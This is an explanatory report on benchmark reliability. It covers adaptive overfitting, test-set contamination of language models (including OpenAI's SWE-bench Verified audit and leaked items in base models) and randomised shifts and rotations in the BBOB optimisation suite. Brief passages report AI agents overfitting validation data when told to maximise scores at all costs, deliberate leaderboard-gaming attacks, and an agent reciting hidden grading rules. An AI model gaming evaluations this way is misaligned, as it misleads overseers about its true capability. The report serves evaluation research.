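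Random search is also a mild test because, unlike AI research agents, it ignores earlier results when choosing the next settings. Bertran and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude up to several hundred attempts at each of eight machine learning tasks, with a validation score after every attempt. Scores on the validation data and on unseen data stayed close throughout. The agents did overfit in a separate experiment, where they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on unseen data.

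### Why rankings held up

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. There are several compatible explanations for why they worked.

Repeated testing inflates scores less when competing models are similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. The figure would have been 62% if the models had made their errors independently. A model that succeeds on nearly the same images as its predecessor also benefits from nearly the same luck, so testing it adds little further risk of an inflated score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, because of this similarity, ImageNet's 50,000 test images can be used to evaluate about four times as many fixed models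 with the same accuracy guarantee.

Bertran and colleagues propose that successful recipes are short. If everything a developer learned from the test scores fits in a message of limited length, the k in the bound becomes the number of possible messages, however many attempts the developer made. To test this, they had one agent compress its best strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the message to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The second agent came within 5% of the first agent's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The evidence is mainly empirical, because the formal guarantee is loose. The guarantee would allow an error of about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items.

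Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, by reacting only when a new model clearly beats the old record. They would then extract little information from the test set. Bertran and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which agents learned only whether each attempt had set a new record. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, so they evidently did not need the finer detail, which reveals the most about a test set.

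*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. With a single ranking, a developer gets information only by setting a new record. If users can weight ten tasks as they like, many more submissions will be best under some weighting, and each can reveal something about the test items. Allouah and Duchi prove that the number of test items needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k needed for general adaptive questions.

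They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Their attack sends each question to one of two existing models at random, tries thousands of these random assignments, and combines the successful ones by majority vote. In one setting, the attacker saw a submission's task scores whenever no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final system then falsely ranked first in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records on the overall score. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and nobody has yet measured how much ordinary development benefits from such detailed feedback.

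### Small test sets and web-trained models

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. One of the Kaggle outliers had 3,307 submissions and only 209 public test items, so the bound is about 17 points even for systems fixed in advance. A competition on insurance purchases had 24,532 submissions, but its bound is 1.1 points because it had 59,657 public items. Among language model benchmarks, MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, has 14,042 items, which gives a bound of 1.9 points for 1,000 systems. A specialised test with 100 questions has the 23-point bound, so a lead of a few points on it may come only from many attempts.

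Training on web data undermines a more basic assumption behind every bound above, that information about the test items reaches a system only through its scores. The assumption roughly held for the standard ImageNet classifiers, which learned from a separate training set. A language model's training data may include the test questions, and Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this would bypass both the short messages and the one-bit feedback. The model's score could then be inflated on its first attempt. The inflation would also depend on each model's training data, so the stable rankings of image classifiers give little reason to expect stable rankings among language models.

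## How do language models come to know a benchmark in advance?

Language models learn from web text, so a model may have been trained on a published benchmark's questions before anyone scores it. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. A developer who collects trillions of words can include a test set without noticing.

### Routes into a model

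The simplest way is for a benchmark's questions and answers to be copied into training data. Suite builders post them online so that others can run the test, and other people then repeat them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) lists academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (discussion threads on a code-hosting site) among the places where answers leak. Paraphrases and translations carry the same information but can get past filters that search for matching text. A developer can also train a model on problems that imitate the benchmark's style and format, without using any test item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test items themselves enter the training data.

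These routes need different remedies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which remedy fails against each.

| Type | What gives the answer away | Remedy that fails | Remedy that can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, verbatim or reworded | Publishing the test and hoping | Keeping items private, or removing them from training data |
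| Derivative | The document behind the item | A private test set | Tracing sources, or combining several in one item |
| Temporal | News of an outcome the item asks about | Checking the item's sources | Asking about outcomes still unknown when training data ends |
| Distributional | A pattern that many items share | Writing new items on the old pattern | Altering items, or generating new ones |
| Acquired | An answer found during the test | Every remedy above | Isolating the system and reviewing its logs |

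A private test set therefore prevents only direct contamination. For example, a hospital could write secret questions about genetic diseases from published case reports, but a model trained on those reports can recall the answers. In temporal contamination, a model is asked to identify the gene that causes a disease from older evidence alone, but its training data includes the later discovery. The acquired type, such as finding the answer by web search, happens after training, so it falls outside the definition of contamination used here.

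Few developers report which types of contamination they have prevented. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model documentation, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents, 5% fully reported the controls used against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so these rates are rough.

### Planting a test set on purpose

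Outsiders rarely know how often a commercial model saw a test item. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into ordinary web text.

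Models trained on up to ten copies of the test set scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. One copy has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies would make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

The models had memorised text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every dose of contamination. But models this small cannot solve competition problems even without such changes, so the experiment could not measure how contamination adds to real mathematical skill.

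Schaeffer and colleagues also found that contamination too slight to raise scores still lowered the loss on the reference solutions, meaning that the models gave the correct text a higher probability. They estimated that, without contamination, no amount of computing power would bring the loss below 3.594. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models fell below that limit. They extrapolated the limit from five small model sizes, so its exact value is uncertain.

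Later training and test settings also matter. Training for longer on fresh text diluted the contamination. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies, but raised it for those trained on more, apparently because they forgot some of the memorised solutions. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the output, from 0 to 1 roughly halved scores for lightly contaminated models but cut them by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a long memorised solution.

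### Problems with the same solution

A language model can learn the solution to a test problem from a training problem that shares no sentence with it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found an example in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published that data. One exercise in MBPP, a suite of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included a differently written program for the same task.

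Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Software picked out the passages most similar to each test item, and another language model judged whether they were equivalent to it. They found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Standard filters mostly detect shared strings, such as a run of 13 matching words, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

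However, the definition of an equivalent is broad and includes a more general problem whose solution would also solve the test item. Flattening a list is also a common exercise, so the 100% figure for MBPP is partly due to how ordinary its problems are.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of training on rewritten benchmark items using MuSR, a suite of reasoning problems set in short stories. They trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten equivalents of MuSR items, four for each item in half of the suite. On the other half, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than versions trained only on clean examples. Discarding the items with equivalents in the training data would therefore not have removed the advantage.

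They estimated that MBPP equivalents occur naturally at a rate of four per 10,000 examples. They had found no natural equivalents of MuSR items in the Olmo 3 data, so the dose is realistic only if the MBPP rate also applies to MuSR. Part of the 11.4-point gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training.

They describe such gains as "shallow generalization" if they extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weaker. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective stories, but it scored close to chance there with or without the extra training. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like the effect of useful programming practice. On ZebraLogic,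 a suite of logic puzzles, training on equivalents barely helped and sometimes lowered the score.

### The SWE-bench Verified case

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI model can fix real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each includes a problem report and the fix that the project's developers adopted. The model sees the report and the code from before that fix, and its own fix must pass hidden tests, including tests the developers wrote for theirs.

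Some of these tests required details that the model could not know. In 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a test that checked for the exact wording of a warning, which the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability.

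In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the suite, that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

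In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected many correct solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task description covered only one. A further 5.1% had other problems.

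OpenAI's audit found faults in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the 500-task suite was faulty. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed.

OpenAI also tested whether models had memorized the tasks. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or problem description for some tasks. Given one task's identification number, Gemini produced the corrected code with the right line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers, so its prompts could have contained hints. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. It published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorized.

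The two faults make each other worse. A skilled programmer can pass good tests without having seen the original fix. Skill is not enough when a test requires an unstated name, but a model that has memorized the fix can supply it. In one task based on Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

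This matters most near the top of the leaderboard. Suppose two models solve all 418 tasks outside the faulty 82, and one has also memorized enough to solve half of the faulty ones. That model leads by 41 tasks, or 8.2 points, without being a better programmer. The best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those would be worth 6.2 points, although the model may not have solved all of them from memory.

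OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It reported that leading models' pass rate on the suite's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that suite too, judged about 30% of its tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and the hidden requirements in its tests.

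### Leaked questions in public base models

Contamination can also reach base models, which have had pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if no part of it was in the input and the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the stored answer.

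Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval. In one run, it wrote out the next four problems in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the test set. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Score with leaked items marked wrong |
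|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last. But it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item without having seen it, so it can greatly overstate how much the leaks inflated scores. If the test found every leaked item, the score each model would have earned without leaks lies between the last two columns. ERNIE could then rank anywhere from first to last, and the only certain ordering is that Hy3 ranks ahead of DeepSeek.

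ERNIE's published GSM8K score fell from 91.21% to 17.21% after the adjustment. Since 80.1% of the questions had leaked, it must have answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the rest. That gap of about 6 points is far smaller than the 74-point drop. It isn't a clean measure of inflation either, because the remaining questions may be harder, or ERNIE may have memorised some of them without writing them out.

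A match is strong evidence of exposure for most suites, but not for WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can work out its partner, and the four models each reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items. A lack of matches also doesn't show that a model wasn't exposed.

The same researchers found signs of leakage in an AI agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, it stated apparent grading rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on one task. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A language model counted these tasks, so the totals are less certain than the verbatim matches.

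### How reliable is detection?

A common test gives a model the beginning of a question and checks whether it can complete the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran this test on seven models with recent competition problems that most of them could not have seen. When the models received 60% of each problem, none produced an exact match. When they received 80%, their completions matched exactly 8.6% of the time, because many of these problems end with a predictable request such as "Find m+n".

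The test can also miss contamination. Anand cites an earlier finding that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when given 60% of their text. A model that other developers built from it completed only 2.6%. The newer model may have lost the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand's data cannot confirm this.

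Other methods look for statistical signs, such as whether a model gives test items unusually high probabilities. Ulurmak and Kurban note that such methods work best on verbatim copies and lose accuracy on paraphrases. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods on 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method compares suspect items with similar items the model has not seen, and raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or content. Another needed more text than a typical benchmark contains.

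A negative result may therefore mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items, m, needed for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate:

m ≈ (2.49 / αe)².

Here α is the share of items that the model saw in training, and e measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items. It is the difference between the two groups' average detector scores, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. If e is 0.5 and the model saw 10% of the items, the test needs about 2,500 items. For a 500-item suite to be enough, the model must have seen at least about 22% of the items. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so these figures are only a guide.

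Detection is weakest for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models and tried ten detection methods. Some methods worked at first but became much less accurate after further training, even though the models' scores stayed inflated. When Wang and colleagues contaminated models that could already reason well, most methods did little better than chance. Many of these methods rely on a model being more confident on questions it has seen, but the contaminated models were also more confident on unseen questions of the same kind.

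Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

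## How do randomised shifts and rotations make an optimisation benchmark harder to exploit?

An optimiser that drifts towards zero loses its advantage if the benchmark puts the optimum somewhere else. The BBOB suite has done this since 2009. A generator shifts, rotates and distorts its 24 functions to produce as many versions as a tester wants. Most researchers run BBOB on COCO, a software platform that supplies the functions, counts how often the optimiser evaluates them and plots the results.

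### Functions, instances and problems

*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) defines a function as a formula with free parameters that works for any number of variables, n. An instance number, j, fixes parameters such as the position of the optimum and the angle of rotation. The triple (n, i, j), where i is the function number, identifies a single problem. For example, Rastrigin with 20 variables and instance number 3 is the same problem for every tester, because j determines all the pseudo-random choices.

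COCO scores an optimiser by its runtime, the number of evaluations it needs to come within a set distance of the best possible value. The smallest such distance is typically 10⁻⁸. The best value of each instance is known, so COCO can compare runtimes across instances even though their best values differ.

Hansen and colleagues treat a change of instance as a repetition of the same experiment. They do not define a function by the absolute location of its optimum, so they average over random locations. Varying the instance also makes it easy to compare random optimisers with deterministic ones, which would otherwise repeat the same run. *Using Well-Understood Single-Objective Functions in Multiobjective Black-Box Optimization Test Suites* (Brockhoff, Tušar and colleagues, 2016) reports that testers usually run 10 to 15 instances of each function, and that COCO's default set may change between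 years to avoid overfitting.

### Building an instance

Each BBOB function starts from a raw function, usually the simplest of its kind. Ait Elhara, Varelas and colleagues (2019), in *COCO*, use the Sharp Ridge function as an example. Its raw form is

z₁² + 100√(z₂² + … + zₙ²),

which has its minimum at zero. When an optimiser submits a point x, the generator computes

z = QΛR(x − x_opt),

evaluates the raw function at z and adds a constant, f_opt. Subtracting x_opt moves the optimum to x_opt. R is a random rotation, Λ stretches each axis by a different factor (from 1 to about 3.2 for this function), and Q is a second random rotation. Stretching between two rotations can turn a square grid of local minima into a slanted one.

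Many of the functions also apply one or both of two distortions, T_osz and T_asy. The table lists what each step stops an optimiser from exploiting in the raw function.

| Step | Effect | Regularity removed |
|---|---|---|
| x − x_opt | Moves the optimum | A fixed optimum, such as zero |
| R and Q | Rotate the function | Separability |
| Λ | Stretches the axes unequally | Equal sensitivity in every direction |
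| T_osz | Adds small, smooth irregularities | An exact, simple formula |
| T_asy | Stretches the positive side of the axes | Symmetry |
| + f_opt | Changes all values by a constant | A known best value |

A function is separable if the best setting of each variable does not depend on the values of the others. An optimiser can then solve n one-variable problems instead of one n-variable problem, which is usually much easier.

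Finck, Hansen and colleagues (2009), in *Function definitions*, give the exact distortions. T_osz multiplies a coordinate x by

exp(0.049[sin(c₁ ln|x|) + sin(c₂ ln|x|)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are 10 and 7.9 for positive x, and 5.5 and 3.1 for negative x. This changes the coordinate by at most about 10%, but it spoils a powerful shortcut. An exact quadratic function of 20 variables has 231 coefficients, so 231 well-chosen evaluations are enough to work out the whole function and calculate its minimum. T_osz makes the function only approximately quadratic. It cannot create new local minima when the generator applies it to the coordinates, because it is continuous and strictly increasing.

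T_asy leaves negative coordinates unchanged and raises a positive coordinate xᵢ to the power 1 + β[(i − 1)/(n − 1)]√xᵢ, where β sets the strength. With β = 0.2, a value of 4 in the last coordinate becomes about 7, while −4 stays at −4. Finck and colleagues included this step because many optimisers draw candidates from a symmetric bell curve, which might give them an advantage on symmetric functions.

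The added constant, f_opt, hides how much improvement is still possible. On the raw Sphere function, the square root of the value is the distance to the optimum, so an optimiser could use it to set the size of its steps. BBOB draws f_opt from a heavy-tailed distribution that puts about half the values between −100 and 100, rounds it to two decimal places and limits it to between −1,000 and 1,000.

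The generator doesn't apply every step to every function. For Sphere, it only applies a shift and adds a constant, since rotating a sphere changes nothing. It also leaves the first five functions separable on purpose. Testers can, for example, compare the separable Ellipsoid with its rotated version to see how much an optimiser relies on separability.

### An example with two variables

Take the raw function f(z) = z₁² + 100z₂², which is 0 at the origin. An optimiser that tries the origin first solves it in one evaluation. Now move the optimum to (2, −1) and rotate by 45 degrees. With u₁ = x₁ − 2 and u₂ = x₂ + 1, the rotated coordinates are

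z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2.

At the origin, u₁ is −2 and u₂ is 1, so z₁² is 4.5 and z₂² is 0.5. The value there is now 4.5 + 100 × 0.5 = 54.5.

The move alone would not trouble an optimiser that searches one coordinate at a time. It could find the best x₁, then the best x₂, and finish after two searches. The rotation prevents this, because in the new coordinates the function is

50.5u₁² + 99u₁u₂ + 50.5u₂².

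The middle term makes the best u₁ depend on u₂. Starting from the origin, the first search along x₁ lowers the value from 54.5 to 1.98. But each later search multiplies the value by (99/101)², or about 0.96, so it takes about 480 searches to get below 10⁻⁸. The valley is as long and narrow as before, but it now runs diagonally, so an optimiser that moves parallel to the axes can only zigzag along it.

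Adding an f_opt of 37.62 would raise the value at the origin to 92.12. This would not affect the coordinate search, but an optimiser designed for a best value of zero would now measure its progress incorrectly.

### Invariance

An optimiser is invariant under a transformation if it behaves equivalently on the original and transformed problems. To define this formally, let T be an invertible transformation of the search space and let f_T(y) = f(T(y)) be the transformed function. Let s be the optimiser's state, such as its current points and step size, and let A_f(s) be its state after one more step on f. The optimiser is invariant under T if there is an invertible transformation of states, Φ, such that

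A_{f_T}(Φ(s)) = Φ(A_f(s))

for every f and s, with matching random numbers. In other words, transforming the state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking a step and then transforming the state. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) defines translation invariance, the shift-invariance that the Grey Wolf Optimizer lacks, in this way.

The definition implies that a runtime measured on f holds for every transformed version of f, including untested ones. Suppose that whenever the first run evaluates x, the second evaluates the matching point y = T⁻¹(x). The second run then receives the value f(T(y)) = f(x). If the two runs begin in matching states, the definition keeps their states matched at every later step, so they receive the same values in the same order and have the same runtime.

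Many optimisers are also unaffected by certain changes to function values, because they are comparison-based: they use only which of two points is better. If g is strictly increasing, g(f(x)) is smaller than g(f(y)) exactly when f(x) is smaller than f(y), so these optimisers behave identically on f and g(f). For example, they behave the same on x² and √|x|, although only x² is convex. Adding f_opt is also a strictly increasing transformation, so it affects only optimisers that use the actual values.

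CMA-ES is invariant to strictly increasing changes of the function values and to any invertible linear transformation of the search space, according to *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024). The tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) notes that invariance to search-space transformations holds only if the starting state is transformed to match. If a run on f starts from a distribution with centre m and covariance matrix C, which describes its shape, the run on f(Ay + b) must start with centre A⁻¹(m − b) and covariance matrix A⁻¹C(A⁻¹)ᵀ.

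This condition matters in practice because a tester doesn't know A and normally starts CMA-ES with a round distribution. Rotation leaves a round distribution unchanged, so only the centre has to match. Stretching changes its shape, so CMA-ES must first adapt its distribution to a narrow valley, which makes it take longer than on Sphere.

An algorithm can easily lose an invariance. *Principled Design of Translation, Scale, and Rotation Invariant Variation Operators for Metaheuristics* (2021) compares a genetic algorithm that combines points by a standard, translation-invariant rule with one whose altered rule lacks this property. When the optimum moved, the standard version followed it, but the altered version always converged to the origin.

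### What rotation reveals about optimisers

Hansen, Ros and colleagues (2011), in *Impacts of invariance in search*, compared CMA-ES with particle swarm optimisation, a popular method that updates each coordinate separately, on functions with long, narrow valleys. When the functions were separable, the particle swarm was up to five times as fast as CMA-ES. Rotating the functions, which made them non-separable, left the performance of CMA-ES unchanged but slowed the particle swarm so much that CMA-ES was faster by orders of magnitude. The particle swarm's runtime became roughly proportional to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A suite with only separable functions would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for anyone with non-separable problems.

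Auger, Hansen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms*, found similar results when they tested five optimisers on functions of 20 variables. On rotated ellipsoids with condition numbers above 1,000, the particle swarm was far slower than the other four. NEWUOA, which fits a quadratic model to the function, also slowed sharply at moderate condition numbers. Its full model is rotation invariant, but they used the recommended version, which needs less computation and is not rotation invariant. Differential Evolution kept its rotation invariance because they switched off crossover, which copies some coordinates from one point and the rest from another.

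Averaging scores over random rotations stops an optimiser from getting a high score through a lucky alignment with the axes, though it does not make the optimiser invariant to rotation. Testers can also examine each transformation separately, as *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) does for translation, scaling, rotation and an added constant.

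### Are the instances equivalent?

COCO's averages are easiest to interpret if the instances of a function are about equally difficult. Brockhoff and colleagues say that instances of the same function are generally more alike than different functions are, though not always for functions with many local minima. The differences can be larger in their own suite, which pairs BBOB functions to create two-objective problems. Reaching the same quality sometimes took up to 100 times as many evaluations on one instance as on another.

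In *BBOB Instance Analysis* (2022), Long, Vermetten and colleagues tested 500 instances of each function in the single-objective suite. They first compared landscape features, which are statistics calculated from a function's values at a sample of points, such as how well a straight-line model fits those values. They calculated 65 features from 100 samples of 1,000 points per instance, then tested every pair of instances for differences.

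Many features differed significantly between instances, even for Sphere. Four functions showed no difference, and differences were generally smaller with 20 variables than with five. The first five instances, which many researchers use, were no less representative than others.

Long and colleagues then ran eight optimisers on all the five-variable instances, 50 times each, a total of 4.8 million runs. Only random search came close to performing equally on all instances of every function. SPSA, a method with a known structural bias, performed differently even across instances of Sphere. The other optimisers were stable on five functions but not on all the rest.

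Differential Evolution and DiagonalCMA, a variant of CMA-ES, also performed differently across instances of some functions, such as Bent Cigar, which contains a narrow rotated ridge. Long and colleagues had expected both methods to be invariant, and suggest that the borders of the search box or the choice of starting points may be responsible. Rotation may be a simpler explanation. It affects Differential Evolution with crossover, and it affects a diagonal version of CMA-ES because that method learns a separate scale for each coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates. This result is therefore not good evidence that instances differ for fully invariant optimisers.

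The tests also detect whether performance differs but don't measure by how much, so a statistically significant difference could be too small to matter when a tester averages over 15 instances. Long and colleagues did not examine whether the choice of instances changes the ranking of optimisers.

In *Impact of spatial transformations on landscape features of CEC2022 basic benchmark problems* (2024), Yin, Vermetten and colleagues studied the transformations one at a time. CEC2022 is a competition suite that officially provides only one instance of each problem. Yin and colleagues took five of its functions, each with ten variables ranging from −100 to 100, made 267 versions of each function, and measured 55 landscape features.

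| Transformation | Effect on the 55 features |
|---|---|
| Moving the function by up to 5 units per coordinate | Most showed no significant change |
| Moving it by much larger amounts | Almost all changed significantly |
| Zooming in or out by a factor of 2 | Almost all changed significantly |
| Rotating it | 17 changed by 1% or more on at least one function |
| Adding 100 to 1,000 to all values | At most one changed significantly |
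| Multiplying all values by 1/64 to 64 | Up to eight changed significantly |

Small transformations can therefore change a function's measured landscape features without necessarily making it harder or easier to optimise. For example, adding a constant altered one feature but has no effect on an optimiser that only compares function values. Yin and colleagues did not run any optimisers, and Long and colleagues had not established a clear link between feature differences and performance. These changes matter more directly when people use the features to choose an optimiser automatically, because the choice could depend on which instances they trained on.

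### How the borders break invariance

The proof that results carry over between instances requires the search boundaries to move with the function. BBOB shifts and rotates the function but keeps the search box fixed, with each coordinate between −5 and 5. An optimiser that treats the box as a hard limit can therefore reach different parts of the function in different instances.

The sphere function illustrates how a shift affects landscape features. If the optimum is at c, the average of (x − c)² over the range from −5 to 5 is 25/3 + c². The average per coordinate is therefore 8.3 if the optimum is at 0 and 24.3 if it is at 4, although the function has the same shape. The effect may be weaker with more variables because the random positions partly average out. Across random optima, the squared distance from the centre has a standard deviation of about 40% of its mean with five variables and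 20% with 20 variables.

The borders can also change how an optimiser behaves. Suppose it samples from a bell curve around the optimum with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 20 coordinates. If the optimum is at the centre, practically every sample falls inside the box. If every coordinate of the optimum is 4, only about 3% do. The optimiser must reject or repair the others, for example by moving them to the nearest border, and its performance then depends on the repair rule. Rotation has a similar effect because it can turn a valley from the middle of a side towards a corner, which is much farther away.

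BBOB's designers intended the suite for unconstrained optimisation. Its functions are defined everywhere, and the search box only indicates where to look. Brockhoff and colleagues state that the optimum is at least one unit from the box's border on every function except Linear Slope. In their account of COCO, Hansen and colleagues note that random translations are equivalent to random starting points for a translation-invariant optimiser, but only "disregarding domain boundaries". Long and colleagues point out that researchers often treat the box as a hard limit anyway, and that COCO's public archive of results does not record who did so.

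### Why Schwefel 2.26 cannot simply be rotated

For some functions, the bounds are part of the definition. Schwefel 2.26 is the sum of −xᵢ sin(√|xᵢ|) over all coordinates, with each xᵢ between −500 and 500. Its lowest point inside the box has every coordinate at about 421, where each term is about −419. But the waves grow with distance from zero, so there are deeper minima outside the box, such as one at −559, where the term is about −557.

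With two variables, the best value inside the box is about −838. If a tester rotates the function by 45 degrees around its optimum, the point (−272, −272), well inside the box, takes the value the original function had at (421, −559). That value is about −976, lower than the supposed optimum. An optimiser that finds this point gets a negative error, and one that finds the intended optimum appears to have failed.

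Ambrosini left Schwefel 2.26 out of the shifted and rotated test set for this reason. A large shift can cause the same problem without any rotation. BBOB includes a Schwefel function but adds a penalty that grows outside the intended region. Finck and colleagues call this penalty essential. BBOB also flips the signs of the function's coordinates at random instead of rotating the function or moving its optimum freely. A transformed variant is valid only if its correct answer is still known, so testers have to check this for each function.

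### Regularities that remain

Most BBOB optima lie between −4 and 4 in every coordinate. This region is only 0.8ⁿ of the box, or about 1% with 20 variables, so an optimiser designed to exploit this could ignore the other 99%. The centre is also still the best first guess on Sphere. Averaged over instances, its error is 5.3 per coordinate, compared with 13.7 for a random point in the box. Long and colleagues found that values were generally lower near the centre across the suite. Favouring the centre gives an optimiser a much smaller advantage than it would if the optimum were at zero, because the centre is almost never the exact answer, but it could still help in a test with few evaluations.

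Some functions have more predictable optima. Each coordinate of the optimum is either 5 or −5 on the Linear Slope function, about ±2.1 on the Schwefel function, and ±1.25 on the Lunacek function. With two variables, an optimiser that knew these numbers would need at most four evaluations to find the optimum. The rotated Rosenbrock function with n variables is defined so that its optimum lies √n/2 from the centre, for n up to 64. With 20 variables this distance is about 2.2, compared with a typical distance of about 10 for a freely placed optimum, so a method biased towards the centre may still benefit.

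Even the constant f_opt can be exploited, because BBOB rounds it to two decimal places. An optimiser that reaches 37.62000001 could detect that it has almost certainly finished. COCO's rules forbid optimisers to use such information, but the formulas are public. The raw functions and the two distortions also stay the same across instances, so researchers have built generators such as *MA-BBOB* (2023) that blend the functions.

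A benchmark can also keep a regularity because removing it would take too much computation. A full rotation of 640 variables needs a matrix with 409,600 entries, so the large-scale version of BBOB that Ait Elhara and colleagues describe rotates variables in blocks of 40 and shuffles their order. The rotated Ellipsoid with 640 variables therefore still splits into 16 independent problems, which an optimiser could solve separately if it identified the blocks.

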